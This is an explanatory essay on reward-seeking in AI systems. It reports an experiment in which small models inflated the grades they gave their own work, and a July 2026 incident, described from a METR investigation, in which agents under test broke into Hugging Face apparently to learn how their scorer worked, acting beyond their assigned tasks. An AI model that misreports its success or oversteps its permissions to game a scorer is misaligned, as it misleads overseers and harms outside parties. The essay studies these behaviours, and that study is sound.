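In the selfgrade condition, Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95. Its actual score stayed near 0.05, compared with an actual score of about 0.20 in the control condition. Self-grades for summaries exceeded actual scores by about 0.92. The gap was about 0.55 even in the honest condition, so much of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence, and the link to reward accounts for the remaining 0.37. For film reviews, which have clear right answers, the gap in the selfgrade condition was only about 0.20. Mistral still got 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can learn both to do a task and to exaggerate its success.

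This is good evidence that letting a model set its own reward leads to inflated grades, at least in small models, but we can infer little from it about whether models want to know how they are scored. The selfgrade condition did not reward good answers, so the models could have learned to give high grades without investigating the reward or representing it as a goal.

An incident in July 2026 involved far more capable systems. AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the attack seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how the test's automated scorer worked, and not by stealing the answers. (METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI systems.)

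Many of the agents involved couldn't pass by honest work, because flaws in the test made their tasks impossible. They also wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers. In this position, an agent that cares only about passing benefits from learning about the scorer but not from learning what its designers want. METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. They therefore look more like agents that are sure of their goal than agents trying to find out what people intended.

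But the agents may not have been maximising the expected value of a score. Training that rewarded persistence could have produced the same behaviour, and an agent's written reasoning may not reveal what caused its actions. The three investigators also spent only six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse more than a thousand long transcripts, and described those agents as often unreliable.

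A controlled experiment could better distinguish these explanations. It could offer a system a truthful answer about either what its designers wanted or how its score is calculated, and vary how much the system must give up for each answer. A system that valued only its score would give something up to learn what its designers wanted only if that helped it predict the score.
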